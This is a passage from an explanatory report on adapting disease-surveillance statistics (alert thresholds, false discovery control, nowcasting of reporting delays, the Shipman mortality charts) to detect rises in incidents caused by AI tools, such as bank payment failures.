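Michael Stoto describes this trade-off in the article on syndromic surveillance in Issues in Science and Technology. Boston and New York pooled symptom counts from all their hospitals, which helps if an outbreak raises the counts everywhere. If all the extra patients went to one hospital, such as the one nearest a political convention, they would not stand out in the city's total.

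The regulator could watch all 100 banks as well as the total, but 100 streams with one false alert per 100 days each would produce one false alert a day. Cutting that to one per 100 days for the whole group requires cutting each bank's false-alert rate to one per 10,000 days. The excess needed to trigger an alert at one bank then rises from 23 failures to about 37, and the chance of catching the 40 extra failures on the first day drops to a little over 50%.

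Watching many narrow streams can still be worth the extra alerts. In *Revisiting Non-Specific Syndromic Surveillance*, Kulessa, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2021) added simulated outbreaks to records from a German emergency department with 165 patients a day. Some methods used only the total number of patients, while others used separate counts for 574 patient characteristics and pairs of characteristics, such as fever together with a fast pulse. A standard control chart on the total scored 0.89 and the best set of separate counts scored 0.22, where 1 is the worst possible score. The outbreaks were hard to detect from the total because the average one was only as large as one standard deviation of daily visits. On a second, fully synthetic dataset, where most outbreaks seemed to affect single characteristics, adding the pairs made the results slightly worse because they brought more false alarms.

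Counting failures separately by software supplier, by version, or by whether an AI tool wrote the latest change might help reveal those caused by AI. A regulator that has only each bank's total cannot split it this way afterwards.

### When counts vary more than chance allows

When counts are overdispersed, their variance is φ × B, and the excess needed to trigger an alert becomes 2.33 × √(φ × B). If φ is 4, as for the bank where each fault stopped four payments, every figure for the smallest excess that triggers an alert doubles.

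A worse problem is variation that all the streams share. Suppose that the weather, the news or the state of the economy moves failures at every bank up or down together, by about 5% from day to day. Pooling does not average this out, as it does with independent failures. The variance is now B + (0.05 × B)², and the second term dominates when B is large:

| Baseline per day | Independent failures | φ = 4 | 5% shared variation |
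|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 47% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.23% | 0.47% | 12% |

The percentages are the smallest rises that trigger an alert. With shared variation, a national total of a million failures a day is no better for detecting a rise than a total of 10,000, and a steady 5% rise caused by AI would not stand out on any single day in either. More data would help only if they accounted for the shared variation, as calendar terms in a regression account for the effects of weekends and paydays.

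Real counts can vary much more than the simple rule predicts, as they did in Seattle. If visits were independent, the standard deviation would be 17% of the mean in the influenza series and 13% in the respiratory series. The actual figures were 28% and 27%, so the respiratory series, though larger, was hardly steadier than the influenza series. Part of the variation is seasonal, and a regression can remove that part.

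The detection results also suggest that the square-root rule understates variation. For a baseline of 35, the rule gives an 85% chance of catching 20 extra cases in a day and near certainty for 35. The regression caught them 46% and 84% of the time. Using the observed standard deviation of 9.9 instead of √35 gives much closer estimates of 38% and 89%. A bank should therefore measure how much its own failure counts vary before relying on the square-root rule. Kulessa and colleagues also found that allowing for overdispersion improved results. On the German data, separate counts with a Poisson model scored 0.49, compared with 0.22 for the negative binomial model, which allows extra variation.

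### Two hundred streams, 730 false alerts

Suppose a national team watches 200 streams of outages, fraud reports and break-ins, and each stream gives a false alert about once every 100 days. In a year the team makes 200 × 365 = 73,000 daily checks and gets about 730 false alerts, or two a day. If the streams vary independently, only about one day in eight has no false alert.

Suppose also that four real events happen that year, and the team detects 54% of them, as the best algorithm did in Seattle. That makes about two true alerts:

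2.16 / (730 + 2.16) = 0.3%

So about one alert in 340 is real. If AI caused one of the four events, fewer than one alert in a thousand would lead to an AI-caused incident. This assumes that each event the team detects triggers one alert. An event that affected twenty streams at once would be easier to recognise.

A more sensitive algorithm would help little, since catching all four events would raise the predictive value only to 0.5%. Reducing false alerts would help far more. At one false alert per 1,000 days in each stream, the team would get 73 a year, and about 5% of alerts would be real if it still caught all four events. It would probably catch fewer, because the threshold would be higher. If the team ignored overdispersion and φ were 4, the 200 streams would raise about 24 false alerts a day.

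Simulations can hide this problem. Noufaily and colleagues got predictive values above 97% for every algorithm, but they warn that these figures are not informative because they put exactly one outbreak into every simulated year. Testing an alarm for AI-caused incidents on data with a planted incident in each series could give similarly inflated values.

The simplest remedy is to wait for a second alert the next day before acting. If days are independent, two alerts in a row happen by chance once in 10,000 days, which cuts the 730 false alerts to about 7. Stoto reports that health departments typically wait a day or two to see whether a count stays high, and notes that this makes detection somewhat slower and less sensitive. Waiting also removes fewer false alerts when bad days tend to follow one another, as when a fault takes two days to fix.

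Alternatively, the team could raise its thresholds until about half its alerts were real. With two true alerts a year, that would allow only about two false ones in 73,000 checks. A stream with a baseline of 100 would then need 40 extra failures in a day to trigger an alert, and the bank's staff might well notice that many without an algorithm. Stoto warned health departments that the gap between what is barely detectable and what is obvious may be small.

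### Average run length

Statisticians have two main ways to put a limit on false alarms. The older one is the *average run length*, the expected number of observations until the first alert when nothing has changed. A stream with a one in 100 chance of a false alert each day has an average run length of 100 days, but it still has about a 10% chance of a false alert in the first ten days.

A long average run length delays detection, though less than one might expect. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, give a lower limit on the delay of any method. For counts that follow a bell curve and rise by δ standard deviations, the limit is approximately

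delay = 2 × ln(average run length) / δ²

when the run length is long. Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds a fixed number of days. For a rise of one standard deviation it adds about 5 days, and for a rise of half a standard deviation about 18. Small rises are therefore where a strict limit on false alarms costs most.

If each of the national team's 200 streams has an average run length of 100 days, the first false alert will come almost immediately. To average 100 days between false alerts across all the streams, each one needs an average run length of about 20,000 days. By the same formula, detecting a rise of one standard deviation then takes about 11 days longer.

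The team can use the average run length to set thresholds that keep false alerts to a number its staff have time to investigate, say four a year. But it cannot work out from the run length alone what share of its alerts will be real, because that also depends on how often real events happen.

### False discovery rate

The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of alerts that are false. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Gandy and Lau (2012), in *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate*, applied to large sets of CUSUM charts. For each stream, the team calculates a p-value, the probability of a count at least this high if nothing is wrong. It ranks the N p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

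p-value at rank k ≤ k × q / N

where q is the chosen rate. It then raises alerts for the k streams with the smallest p-values.

With 200 streams and q at 10%, a single unusual stream is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0005 or less, or about 33 extra failures on a baseline of 100. If ten streams rise together, each needs a p-value of only 0.005 or less, or about 26 extra failures. The procedure is therefore well suited to detecting a bad update that reaches many banks on the same day, because the evidence from each bank lowers the threshold for the others.

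Controlling the false discovery rate is less suited to long quiet periods. When nothing is wrong, every alert is false, and with q at 10% the procedure raises at least one alert on about 10% of days, or about 36 days a year. If the team also detected four real events, roughly nine in ten of its alert days would be false alarms, even though it controlled the rate at 10% every day. This can happen because the rate is an average over all days, and a day without alerts counts as zero. *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams* (2017) also cautions that controlling the rate at each point in time does not directly give the average run length.

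Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any method with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of one. For example, if no stream ever changes, a team that reports at the first alert has a false discovery rate of one, even if that alert took 10,000 days to arrive. They propose limiting "error over patience" instead, which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A limit of 0.001 per day would guarantee an average run length of at least 1,000 days. It would also keep the false discovery rate to at most 10% for any rule that reports after 100 days on average, including rules that wait for several streams to change.

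Controlling the rate over time in a single stream is also difficult when events are rare. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, studied methods that start with an allowance for false alarms, use a little of it on every test and regain some with each alert. If nothing happens for a long time, the allowance runs down and the threshold becomes so strict that the method can no longer detect anything. They say that anomalies typically make up less than 1% of observations. The national team has four events in 73,000 daily checks, so its allowance could easily run out before the first one. To keep the threshold from becoming too strict, they give older decisions less and less weight. The guarantee then applies mainly to recent alerts, so a team that wants to know how many of the whole year's alerts were false would still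 have to investigate and count them.

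## What has this kind of surveillance caught and missed in practice?

In a simulation, the researcher knows which days belong to the outbreak, but the staff of a working system have to find out whether each alert was real, and they learn about a missed outbreak only if somebody else reports it. New York City's health department went back to check whether its alerts were real and whether it had missed outbreaks, and the CDC published the results in 2005.

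### Three years of alerts in New York

*Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* (Balter, Weiss and colleagues) reviews all 236 alerts that the city's emergency-room system raised for vomiting or diarrhoea between November 2001 and August 2004. Of these, 98 were citywide and 138 were for clusters of patients at one hospital or in one postal code.

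Seventy-three of the 98 citywide alerts came during the yearly outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus, two common stomach viruses. The department also believed that a rise in diarrhoea after the August 2003 blackout was real. Staff could not link any other citywide alert, or any of the 138 local ones, to an outbreak.

Both results are less certain than they look. Norovirus usually spreads in autumn and winter and rotavirus in spring, so some of the 73 alerts may have fallen in those seasons by chance. Some of the local alerts may have been real outbreaks that nobody could confirm, because emergency-room notes contained little information about what patients had been exposed to and few patients had laboratory tests. Staff documented only 20 of the 236 investigations.

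The department also knew of 49 outbreaks of stomach illness in the same period, each with more than ten people ill. None of them raised an alert. In 36 of the outbreaks, few or no patients went to an emergency room. In two others, many patients were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the remaining 11, patients did go to the city's emergency rooms, but some chose hospitals outside the system and others arrived over several days or weeks. Triage staff logged some groups under a label such as "school incident", which the program could not sort into a syndrome.

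In one of the missed outbreaks, 150 children at a grade school fell ill. Sixty-five of them went to the same emergency room, which did not send data to the system. A doctor there reported the outbreak that day. Balter and colleagues later obtained the hospital's records and ran them through the usual analysis. With those records, the system would have raised an alert for diarrhoea in the school's postal code, where there were six patients and the expected number was 0.2. But that alert ranked 25th among the 138 local alerts, so staff would probably not have investigated it.

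The system counted vomiting and diarrhoea separately and all ages together, which split the children between two counts and mixed them with adults. A separate analysis of children aged 5 to 17 gave stronger alerts on that day and the next. But a daily check of four age groups and three combinations of symptoms would have added 296 alerts a year to the 86 or so that staff already had. Splitting bank failures by supplier and software version would similarly increase the number of alerts.

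*Innovative Uses for Syndromic Surveillance* (O'Connell, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) describes how Miami-Dade County found some small outbreaks by searching emergency-room complaints daily for terms such as "meningitis" and "food poisoning". One evening in August 2008, five patients came to the same hospital within about two hours with complaints that mentioned meningococcemia, a dangerous blood infection, or exposure to it. They did not trigger an automated alert, and the hospital had not phoned the health department. The search allowed the department to give preventive treatment to 36 close contacts. The searches also found outbreaks at a homeless shelter, a restaurant and an assisted living facility. About 42% of the matches were irrelevant, such as a chicken bone in the throat rather than chicken pox.

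Word searches might work for outages too, if engineers write down which tool made a change. They would miss incidents where nobody suspected AI enough to mention it.

### Early warning of seasonal illness

Some other systems have had better results, mainly with illnesses that return every year. *Early Detection and Monitoring of Gastrointestinal Infections Using Syndromic Surveillance* (Adedire, Love and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of systems in routine use across ten countries.

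| Can the system detect stomach infections earlier than traditional surveillance? | Studies |
|---|---|
| It has the potential to | 16 |
| It has the potential to, with limitations | 3 |
| Only in combination with traditional surveillance | 1 |
| Unclear | 7 (24%) |
| No | 2 |

Sixteen favourable studies are a small majority, but "potential" is weaker evidence than a list of outbreaks caught. The review also left out outbreaks from contaminated food and water, which can be the kind of sudden event where an early alarm would be most useful. Its clearest examples of early warning concern norovirus. In England, a rule based on calls about vomiting to a telephone health line provided up to four weeks' notice of pressure on the health service. An internet-based system called Websök was two to three weeks ahead of laboratory data.

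*Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections* (Baum, Dörre and colleagues, 2025) found a shorter lead in Germany. The researchers counted visits for diarrhoea, vomiting or a diagnosed gut infection at seven emergency departments from January 2019 to June 2023. They compared the weekly totals with official reports, mostly laboratory-confirmed, of norovirus, rotavirus, salmonella and campylobacter. The correlation was highest, at 0.73, between each week's visits and the following week's reports.

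That one-week lead applies to trends. The team used past data and had not yet added an algorithm to raise alerts, so the study doesn't show that anyone would have recognised an outbreak a week sooner. Part of the correlation probably comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when both series fell steeply and later recovered. Baum and colleagues state that the system does not aim to find every small event. Only 7 of the 43 available departments met their standards for complete and reliable data, and voluntary outage reports could easily have similar gaps.

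These studies give good evidence that early counts can follow a large outbreak that health officials already expect or know about, but much weaker evidence that they can reveal a small outbreak first. In 2004, Heffernan and colleagues similarly concluded that New York's systems were useful for large citywide increases in common viruses but did not detect contained outbreaks earlier than traditional reporting did. Balter and colleagues wrote that their system had "functioned more as a back-up system to traditional reporting".

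Surveillance is still useful for following a known event. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, New York's surveillance counts reassured officials that there was no citywide surge of acutely ill patients. In Germany in 2012, health workers used spreadsheets and emails to identify about 11,000 cases in an outbreak caused by frozen strawberries. If one company traced a failure to an AI tool, outage counts might similarly help show how far the fault had spread.

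### The patients of Harold Shipman

The murders by Harold Shipman, a British family doctor, may be the closest precedent for a hidden cause behind routine-looking events. He killed at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998. Most were older women, and the death of an elderly patient at home is an ordinary event in a family doctor's work.

A comparison of death totals made afterwards gave a surprisingly accurate estimate of the number of Shipman's victims aged 65 or over. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Richard Baker, a professor who reviewed Shipman's practice, compared the death certificates Shipman had signed with the number expected from other local doctors. Baker estimated 224 excess deaths in this age group, and a year later a public inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims.

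To find out when a chart could have raised an alert, statisticians used a sequential probability ratio test, a close relative of the CUSUM. It compares observed deaths, O, with expected deaths, E. For a test designed to detect a doubled death rate, and if deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the score is

score = O × ln 2 − E

A doctor with 40 deaths against an expected 40 scores −12.3, while 80 deaths against the same expected number gives a score of 15.5. In *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, Spiegelhalter (2024) plotted Shipman's score against thresholds for several error rates. The strictest error rate, one in a million, corresponds to a score of about 13.8. He concluded that an alarm was possible in 1985, after about 40 deaths and 13 years before Shipman's arrest. He later told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a public inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester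 Hospital in England, that the deaths of female patients alone would have been enough to raise an alarm.

*Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) dated the alarm to either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparison used. But nobody was collecting the necessary data in 1985, and researchers who later tried to build a monitoring system from routine records could go back only to 1993. Edile Murdoch, a doctor who gave evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, estimated that a chart based on those records would have given about 18 months' warning. The analysts also knew which doctor to examine, just as the Milwaukee investigators knew which medicine to examine.

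A real monitoring system would have had to pick Shipman out from thousands of doctors. *Following Shipman*, a pilot study, applied CUSUM charts to 1,009 family doctors in five English health authorities from 1993 to 1999. The charts flagged Shipman and 32 others with a threshold meant to detect a rise of two standard deviations, and Shipman and 11 others with a stricter threshold of four. At the same rates, the looser threshold would have flagged about 860 innocent doctors among all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales, and the stricter one about 300.

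In a second *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter* (2025), Spiegelhalter calls Shipman's death rate extreme but not a clear outlier, because some other doctors had higher rates. Rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after the researchers adjusted for patients' ages, and the records contained little else about patients' risk of dying. The one-in-a-million error rate holds only if the expected number of deaths is right.

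The method also depended on each death certificate naming the doctor who signed it, which let analysts count deaths by doctor. About 200 extra deaths over two decades would not have stood out in a national total. Many AI-caused incidents lack a comparable detail. If an outage report does not name the AI tool or supplier involved, analysts cannot group the failures by tool or supplier.

### Who reviews the alerts

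In New York, an analyst and a physician decided together whether and how far to investigate an alert. For a citywide alert, staff first checked whether most of the patients came from one or a few hospitals. For a local one, they read the list of patients' ages and complaints. They also looked for a matching rise in other data, such as medicine sales, and called the emergency rooms. If they were still concerned, they asked for the hospital's log for that morning. Most hospitals had to photocopy the paper log, black out the names and fax it, and the department then coded it by hand.

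Staff often waited a day to see whether a count stayed high, and finding the cause took much longer. In mid-February 2004, the system recorded 1,803 patients with vomiting over two days, when 1,487 were expected. The department sent five clinics specimen kits for 20 children and got samples back from ten of the children. Laboratory results pointing to norovirus arrived on 24 March, more than five weeks after the alert. By then, investigations of other outbreaks had suggested that norovirus was spreading in the city.

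The 11 doctors flagged alongside Shipman also needed investigation. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) covers five of them. Two experienced family doctors read the records of 153 patients who had died, and the team found no evidence of poor care. The most likely explanation for the high death rates was that the five doctors had many patients in nursing homes. In 39 cases, however, the notes contained too little information for either reviewer to be sure they would have signed the death certificate. The investigation cost several thousand pounds.

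Billett and colleagues were uneasy about accepting even this explanation without knowing more about the homes, because care in nursing homes can be poor. An analyst could make a similar mistake by dismissing a rise in payment failures because the bank had just released new software, without asking whether AI wrote it.

Some rises never reach a reviewer because the alert threshold is too high. The Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, had a tool that monitored thousands of mortality indicators and notified a person of possible outliers. Spiegelhalter, who helped to design it, explains that it looked only for clear outliers because staff would otherwise have had too many alerts. The tool raised no alert when deaths in the newborn unit at the Countess of Chester Hospital rose to eight in 2015, from between one and three a year in 2010 to 2014.

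Spiegelhalter calculates that the probability of eight or more deaths was 0.008 if the underlying rate had not changed. That would trigger an alert in a more sensitive system. But the UK has about 150 such units, so about one a year would reach that level by chance.

### Ranking unusual data instead of raising alerts

Reviewers may also stop using alerts altogether, as they did at Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group, which compiles public-health data from across the United States and monitors up to five million data points a day. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group tried automated alerts and got tens of thousands a day. When an alert was uninteresting, reviewers could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong. They went back to inspecting charts by hand, guided partly by what they had heard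 on the news.

The group then replaced the alerts with a ranked list. An algorithm scores each data point by how far it departs from what reviewers would expect. Unlike raw counts, these scores can be compared across streams. Reviewers work through the list and decide when to stop. They record the type and severity of each event, and can combine related events, such as repeated spikes of respiratory illness in several parts of Puerto Rico, into a larger one.

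During a three-month evaluation, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as before. A session that used to produce one or two events could produce up to 49. Joshi and colleagues measured this gain against the manual inspection that had replaced alerts, although they summarise it as a gain over alert-based methods. The new system was about five times as fast as an earlier prototype that only displayed the top-ranked streams, so ranking accounts for only part of the gain. Filters, maps and other interface changes probably account for much of the rest.

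The team had only three reviewers, and the events they recorded included both data errors and public-health problems. The evaluation did not test whether they found outbreaks earlier. *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues), a later version of the study, adds that reviewers missed far more events because they never saw them than because they misjudged them. About 14% of the events they evaluated came from a data point near the one the algorithm had picked out, so a person still had to check the surrounding data.

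A ranked list would suit a small team monitoring outages or fraud, because the team could spend its available time on the largest anomalies. But the list would be better for following large events than for being the first to find small ones. A small rise in incidents caused by one faulty AI tool would be unlikely to rank near the top unless someone had already grouped the incidents by tool, as the death certificates grouped Shipman's victims under his name.

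## How much warning do reporting delays take away?

New York's analysts could act on the previous day's emergency-room visits because hospitals sent their records every day. Outages, frauds and break-ins can take weeks or even years to appear in any data. An alarm cannot react to an event missing from the data, and missing events also distort the counts it uses.

### Four stages of delay

Suppose an AI coding tool writes a faulty change to a bank's payment software, and the change goes live on 1 March. The bank discovers the problem on 4 March and reports it to a regulator on 20 March. The regulator publishes the case on 30 April. The case enters a list of AI incidents only in June, when an engineer reviewing old incidents finds that an AI tool wrote the change.

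Discovery is sometimes the slowest stage. *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari and Dallal, 2022) cites a major cyber incident at the hotel company Marriott in 2014 that was not reported until 2018. It estimates that organisations discover only 8% to 18% of cyber events right away. After discovery, moving the data can add more delay. *Improving Detection Timeliness by Modeling and Correcting for Data Availability Delays* gives the example of large health systems that combine records across a national network before sending them to the surveillance system.

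The last stage, when someone recognises an event as AI-related, can add years. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. Of the 144 with a date, 88 had happened before May, 53 of them before 2026. Some of these older incidents came from deliberate searches of past news. For example, reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to search older local news and add earlier cases.

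An alarm that counts all failed payments can skip this last stage, just as emergency-room counts can skip the laboratory.

### Why the newest counts look like a decline

Reports of recent events have had less time to arrive, so the newest counts are nearly always too low. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it can make a steady series appear to fall. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin, 2020) warns of "an illusion of a downward trend" in Swedish figures for infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

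Atherton's list shows the same pattern. It has 28 incidents dated May, 13 dated June and 15 dated July. This drop doesn't show that harm from AI halved, because eight of the May incidents concern Kosovo and some events from late July were processed too late for the list. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the database's totals for earlier years are also still being revised. When Sangari and Dallal corrected a set of cyber incidents for late reports, an apparent decline in recent months became an increase.

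Most health agencies either show uncorrected counts or leave out the latest days, according to Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Omitting those days avoids showing a false decline, but it also removes the data most useful for an early alarm.

### Filling in the reporting triangle

*Nowcasting* means estimating how many events have already happened but have not yet been reported. It starts from a table that counts events by the day they happened and how long they took to be reported. Here is the table for the bank from the first section, as of Tuesday evening. For simplicity, it covers only working days, and every report arrives within three working days.

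| Day of failure | Reported same day | 1 day later | 2 days later | 3 days later | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 610 | 145 | 155 | 90 | 1,000 |
| Thursday | 590 | 155 | 145 | 110 | 1,000 |
| Friday | 600 | 160 | 158 | – | 918 |
| Monday | 720 | 180 | – | – | 900 |
| Tuesday | 630 | – | – | – | 630 |

The filled cells form a rough triangle, so statisticians call the table a reporting triangle. Insurers use similar tables to estimate claims that customers haven't made yet, and *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* adapts the insurers' "chain ladder" method to disease counts.

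First, the bank works out how quickly reports normally arrive. Its reports for Wednesday and Thursday are complete and cover 2,000 failures. Customers and shops reported 60% of these (1,200) on the day they happened, 75% by the next day, and 90% by the day after that.

Second, the bank divides each incomplete count by the share of failures it would normally know about by now. It knows of 900 failures on Monday and would normally know of 75%, so it estimates a total of 900 / 0.75 = 1,200.

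Third, it works out a margin of error. If failures are independent and p is the share normally known, the standard error is approximately

√(estimate × (1 − p) / p)

and about 95% of errors should be smaller than twice that.

| Day | Known | Share normally known | Estimated total | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 918 | 90% | 1,020 | ±21 |
| Monday | 900 | 75% | 1,200 | ±39 |
| Tuesday | 630 | 60% | 1,050 | ±52 |

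The raw counts fall from 1,000 to 630 over the five days and don't show how bad Monday was. Monday's corrected figure is above the bank's alert threshold of 1,150 even at the low end of its margin of error, so the bank can raise an alert on Tuesday evening. Without the correction, it would have to wait until Thursday for Monday's known total to pass the threshold.

The margin grows quickly when few reports are in. If the bank normally knew of only 10% of failures at this point, an estimate of 1,000 would have a margin of ±186. Overdispersion also widens the margin. If failures came in groups of four that shops reported together, Monday's margin would double to ±78, and the bank could no longer be confident that the total was above 1,150.

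These margins also assume that the bank knows the reporting shares exactly, but two complete days are too few to establish them. If the true share for Monday were 80%, the estimate would be 1,125 and there would be no alert. Johnson and colleagues base the margin for today's estimate on the size of the method's past errors. They repeat the nowcast for earlier dates, using only the reports available at the time, and compare the results with the final counts. On German data for COVID-19 hospital admissions, the resulting 95% intervals contained the final figure 96% of the time. Their method also uses the incomplete rows of the triangle to estimate the shares, so it can account for how quickly the latest reports are arriving.

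### How late reports of AI incidents are

Abraham and colleagues measured the delay between the incident date and the report date in the AI Incident Database. The mean delay for autonomous vehicles was 170 days, but a few very long delays raised that average, so the typical delay was shorter.

They fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the delays follow a bell curve. The logarithms have a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59. These figures must refer to days, because in months the median delay would be 17 months, far longer than the mean of 170 days. The share of incidents reported within t days is then

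Φ((ln t − 2.84) / 2.59)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. This gives a median of 17 days. About 37% of incidents are known after a week, 59% after 30 days and 88% after a year. It takes more than three years to reach 95%.

The real delays may be even longer, because the team excluded delays of more than five years and recent incidents with long delays were not yet in the data. If the report date is the date of a news article, the figures also leave out the time between the article's publication and an editor adding the case to the database.

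The team corrected only the latest six months of vehicle incident counts, on the basis that 95% of reports arrive within that time. On their fitted curve, the share is 82%. If the curve is right, the count for a month just outside the correction window would still be almost a fifth too low.

Reports of deepfake incidents arrive much faster. Since 2021 the median delay has been one day and the mean 17 days, and 97.7% of incidents were reported within four months. Before 2019, delays of several years were common. I suspect the one-day median partly reflects how people date these incidents, since the date given for a fake video may be the day someone noticed it. The figures also leave out frauds that victims have not discovered, because those have no date.

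The team multiplied the latest month's count by up to five to prevent a false drop at the end of the deepfake series. That limit seems high. If half of all incidents are reported within a day, more than half of a month's incidents should be known by the end of the month, so the multiplier should be less than two. A fivefold correction would also be very uncertain. It would turn two known incidents into an estimate of ten, with a margin of about ±12.

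### When the delay itself changes

Nowcasting assumes that reports arrive at their usual speed. Suppose a news story about payment errors prompts shops to check their accounts at once, so the bank hears of 90% of Monday's failures by Tuesday instead of the usual 75%. If Monday was ordinary, with 1,000 failures, the bank would know of 900. Dividing by the usual 75% would again give a nowcast of 1,200 and trigger a false alert.

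On Tuesday evening the bank cannot yet tell this case from a real surge, but Wednesday's reports would help. If failures really surged to 1,200, those reports should bring the known total for Monday to about 1,080. If shops merely reported sooner, the total cannot go above 1,000.

Slower reporting has the opposite effect, and an incident can slow reporting by overloading the staff who record failures. If Monday has 1,200 failures but the bank has logged only 60% of them by Tuesday, it knows of 720 and estimates a total of 960, which is too low to trigger the alarm.

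Delays do change during real emergencies. *The early phase of the COVID-19 outbreak in Lombardy, Italy* (2020) found that they became shorter as the outbreak went on, although it still took about two weeks from the start of symptoms for 90% of recorded cases to appear. Among the cyber incidents that Sangari and Dallal studied, the average for the shorter delays rose from less than 60 days before early 2016 to about 140 days in early 2018. The researchers tested their corrections against the reports that arrived over the following year. Those made at the end of 2017 were too low for recent months, and most of those made a year later were too high.

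One remedy is to estimate the shares from recent reports only, as *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) does. But a shorter history has fewer reports, which makes the shares less certain. Delays changed over time in the German hospital data, yet Johnson and colleagues got better results with a longer history. Doubling it reduced their error score by 6%, and halving it increased the score by 8%. Using shares from another group can add even more error. When Johnson and colleagues applied national delays to children under five, whose cases were reported faster than average, the error score more than doubled.

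When incidents are becoming more frequent, delays can also look shorter than they are. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) describes this bias in growing epidemics. Suppose people report half of all AI incidents in the month they happen and half in the next month, while the number of incidents doubles every month. If 50 incidents happened last month and 100 happen this month, this month brings 25 late reports and 50 prompt ones. Someone who looks only at this month's reports would conclude that two thirds of incidents are reported promptly. They would then divide 50 by two thirds and estimate that 75 incidents happened this month, a quarter too few. The reporting triangle avoids this error because it groups incidents by when they happened.

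A new reporting law is harder to handle, because it can change how many incidents people report as well as how quickly. If companies used to report half of their incidents and the law raises that to 80%, the count rises by 60% even if the number of incidents stays the same. Nowcasting cannot remove that increase, since it estimates only how many reports will eventually arrive. Analysts would have to start a new baseline when the law takes effect, and would at first have little history to compare against.

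### Alerting early or waiting

The simplest way to avoid incomplete counts is to count events by the date of the report. Struchen, Vial and Andersson (2017), in *Value of evidence from syndromic surveillance*, explain that most surveillance systems do this, often because nobody knows the date of the event. But counting this way spreads a sudden rise over several days. The bank's 200 extra failures on Monday would add about 120 reports on Monday, 30 on Tuesday, 30 on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. With the usual 1,000 reports a day, no day would pass 1,150, so there would be no alert.

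If the bank counts by the date of the event, it has to decide how long to wait for late reports. An alarm based on partial data needs a larger rise. For a baseline of B of which only a share p is known, the excess required by the square-root rule rises from 2.33 × √B to

2.33 × √(B / p)

This example assumes a stream that normally has 100 incidents a day and the same delays as the autonomous-vehicle reports. The real vehicle data have at most four incidents a month, far too few for this calculation. The last column shows the false rise that would appear if the median reporting delay fell from 17 days to 10 and the analysts did not notice.

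| Time waited | Share known | Smallest rise that triggers an alert | False rise from faster reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 37% | 39% | 22% |
| 30 days | 59% | 30% | 13% |
| 6 months | 82% | 26% | 6% |
| 1 year | 88% | 25% | 4% |

If delays are stable, waiting longer than a month helps little, because the next eleven months lower the smallest detectable rise only from 30% to 25%. Waiting helps more when delays might have changed. The faster reporting would raise the chance of a false alert from 1% to about 18% after a week, but only to about 3% after a year. A team has good reason to wait after a burst of publicity, but a harmful AI tool might remain in use in the meantime.

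The team can also test each day more than once. *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks from laboratory data with reporting delays* (Noufaily, Farrington and Garthwaite, 2016) describes how to monitor the current period together with a chosen number of past ones, so that late reports can still contribute to an alert. More tests mean more false alerts, so the team may have to raise the threshold.

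Struchen and colleagues measured how much warning reporting delays take away, using data on Swiss cattle deaths. Farmers had to report deaths on the farm within three days, and more than 80% of reports arrived within a week. The team tested two detection methods that both allowed for reporting delays. One looked for a single day with an unusually high count. The other compared how well an outbreak and ordinary conditions explained up to 30 days of counts. The team simulated 200 outbreaks of each of two sizes and set every alarm threshold so that a typical run had no false alarm for about 11 months.

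| Method and outbreak size | Median days to detection, no delay | Median days to detection, with delay |
|---|---|---|
| Single high day, small outbreak | 11 | 23.5 |
| Evidence over 30 days, small outbreak | 7 | 7.5 |
| Single high day, large outbreak | 5 | 7 |
| Evidence over 30 days, large outbreak | 4 | 5 |

When reports were a few days late, the single-day method gave almost two weeks less warning of small outbreaks. Part of that loss comes from outbreaks it never found, which were counted as taking 31 days to detect. It detected 52% of small outbreaks when reports were late, while the other method detected 92% with or without delays.

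The second method did better partly because the team gave it a description of what an outbreak would look like. When they described large, steep outbreaks, it detected fewer of the small ones. Nobody yet has a set of past AI-caused incidents to base such a description on, so the method's advantage would probably be smaller for payment failures than for outbreaks in cattle.

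## Can several weak signals make a strong one?

A rise too small to stand out in one data stream may still appear in several at once. *Signal fusion* means combining evidence from several streams into one judgement. Suppose a national team watches daily totals of outage reports, fraud complaints and computer break-ins, and one day each total is 1.5 standard deviations above its baseline. A total that high occurs by chance about one day in 15, so none of the three raises an alert.

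If the streams are independent, the team can add their standardised scores and divide by the square root of the number of streams:

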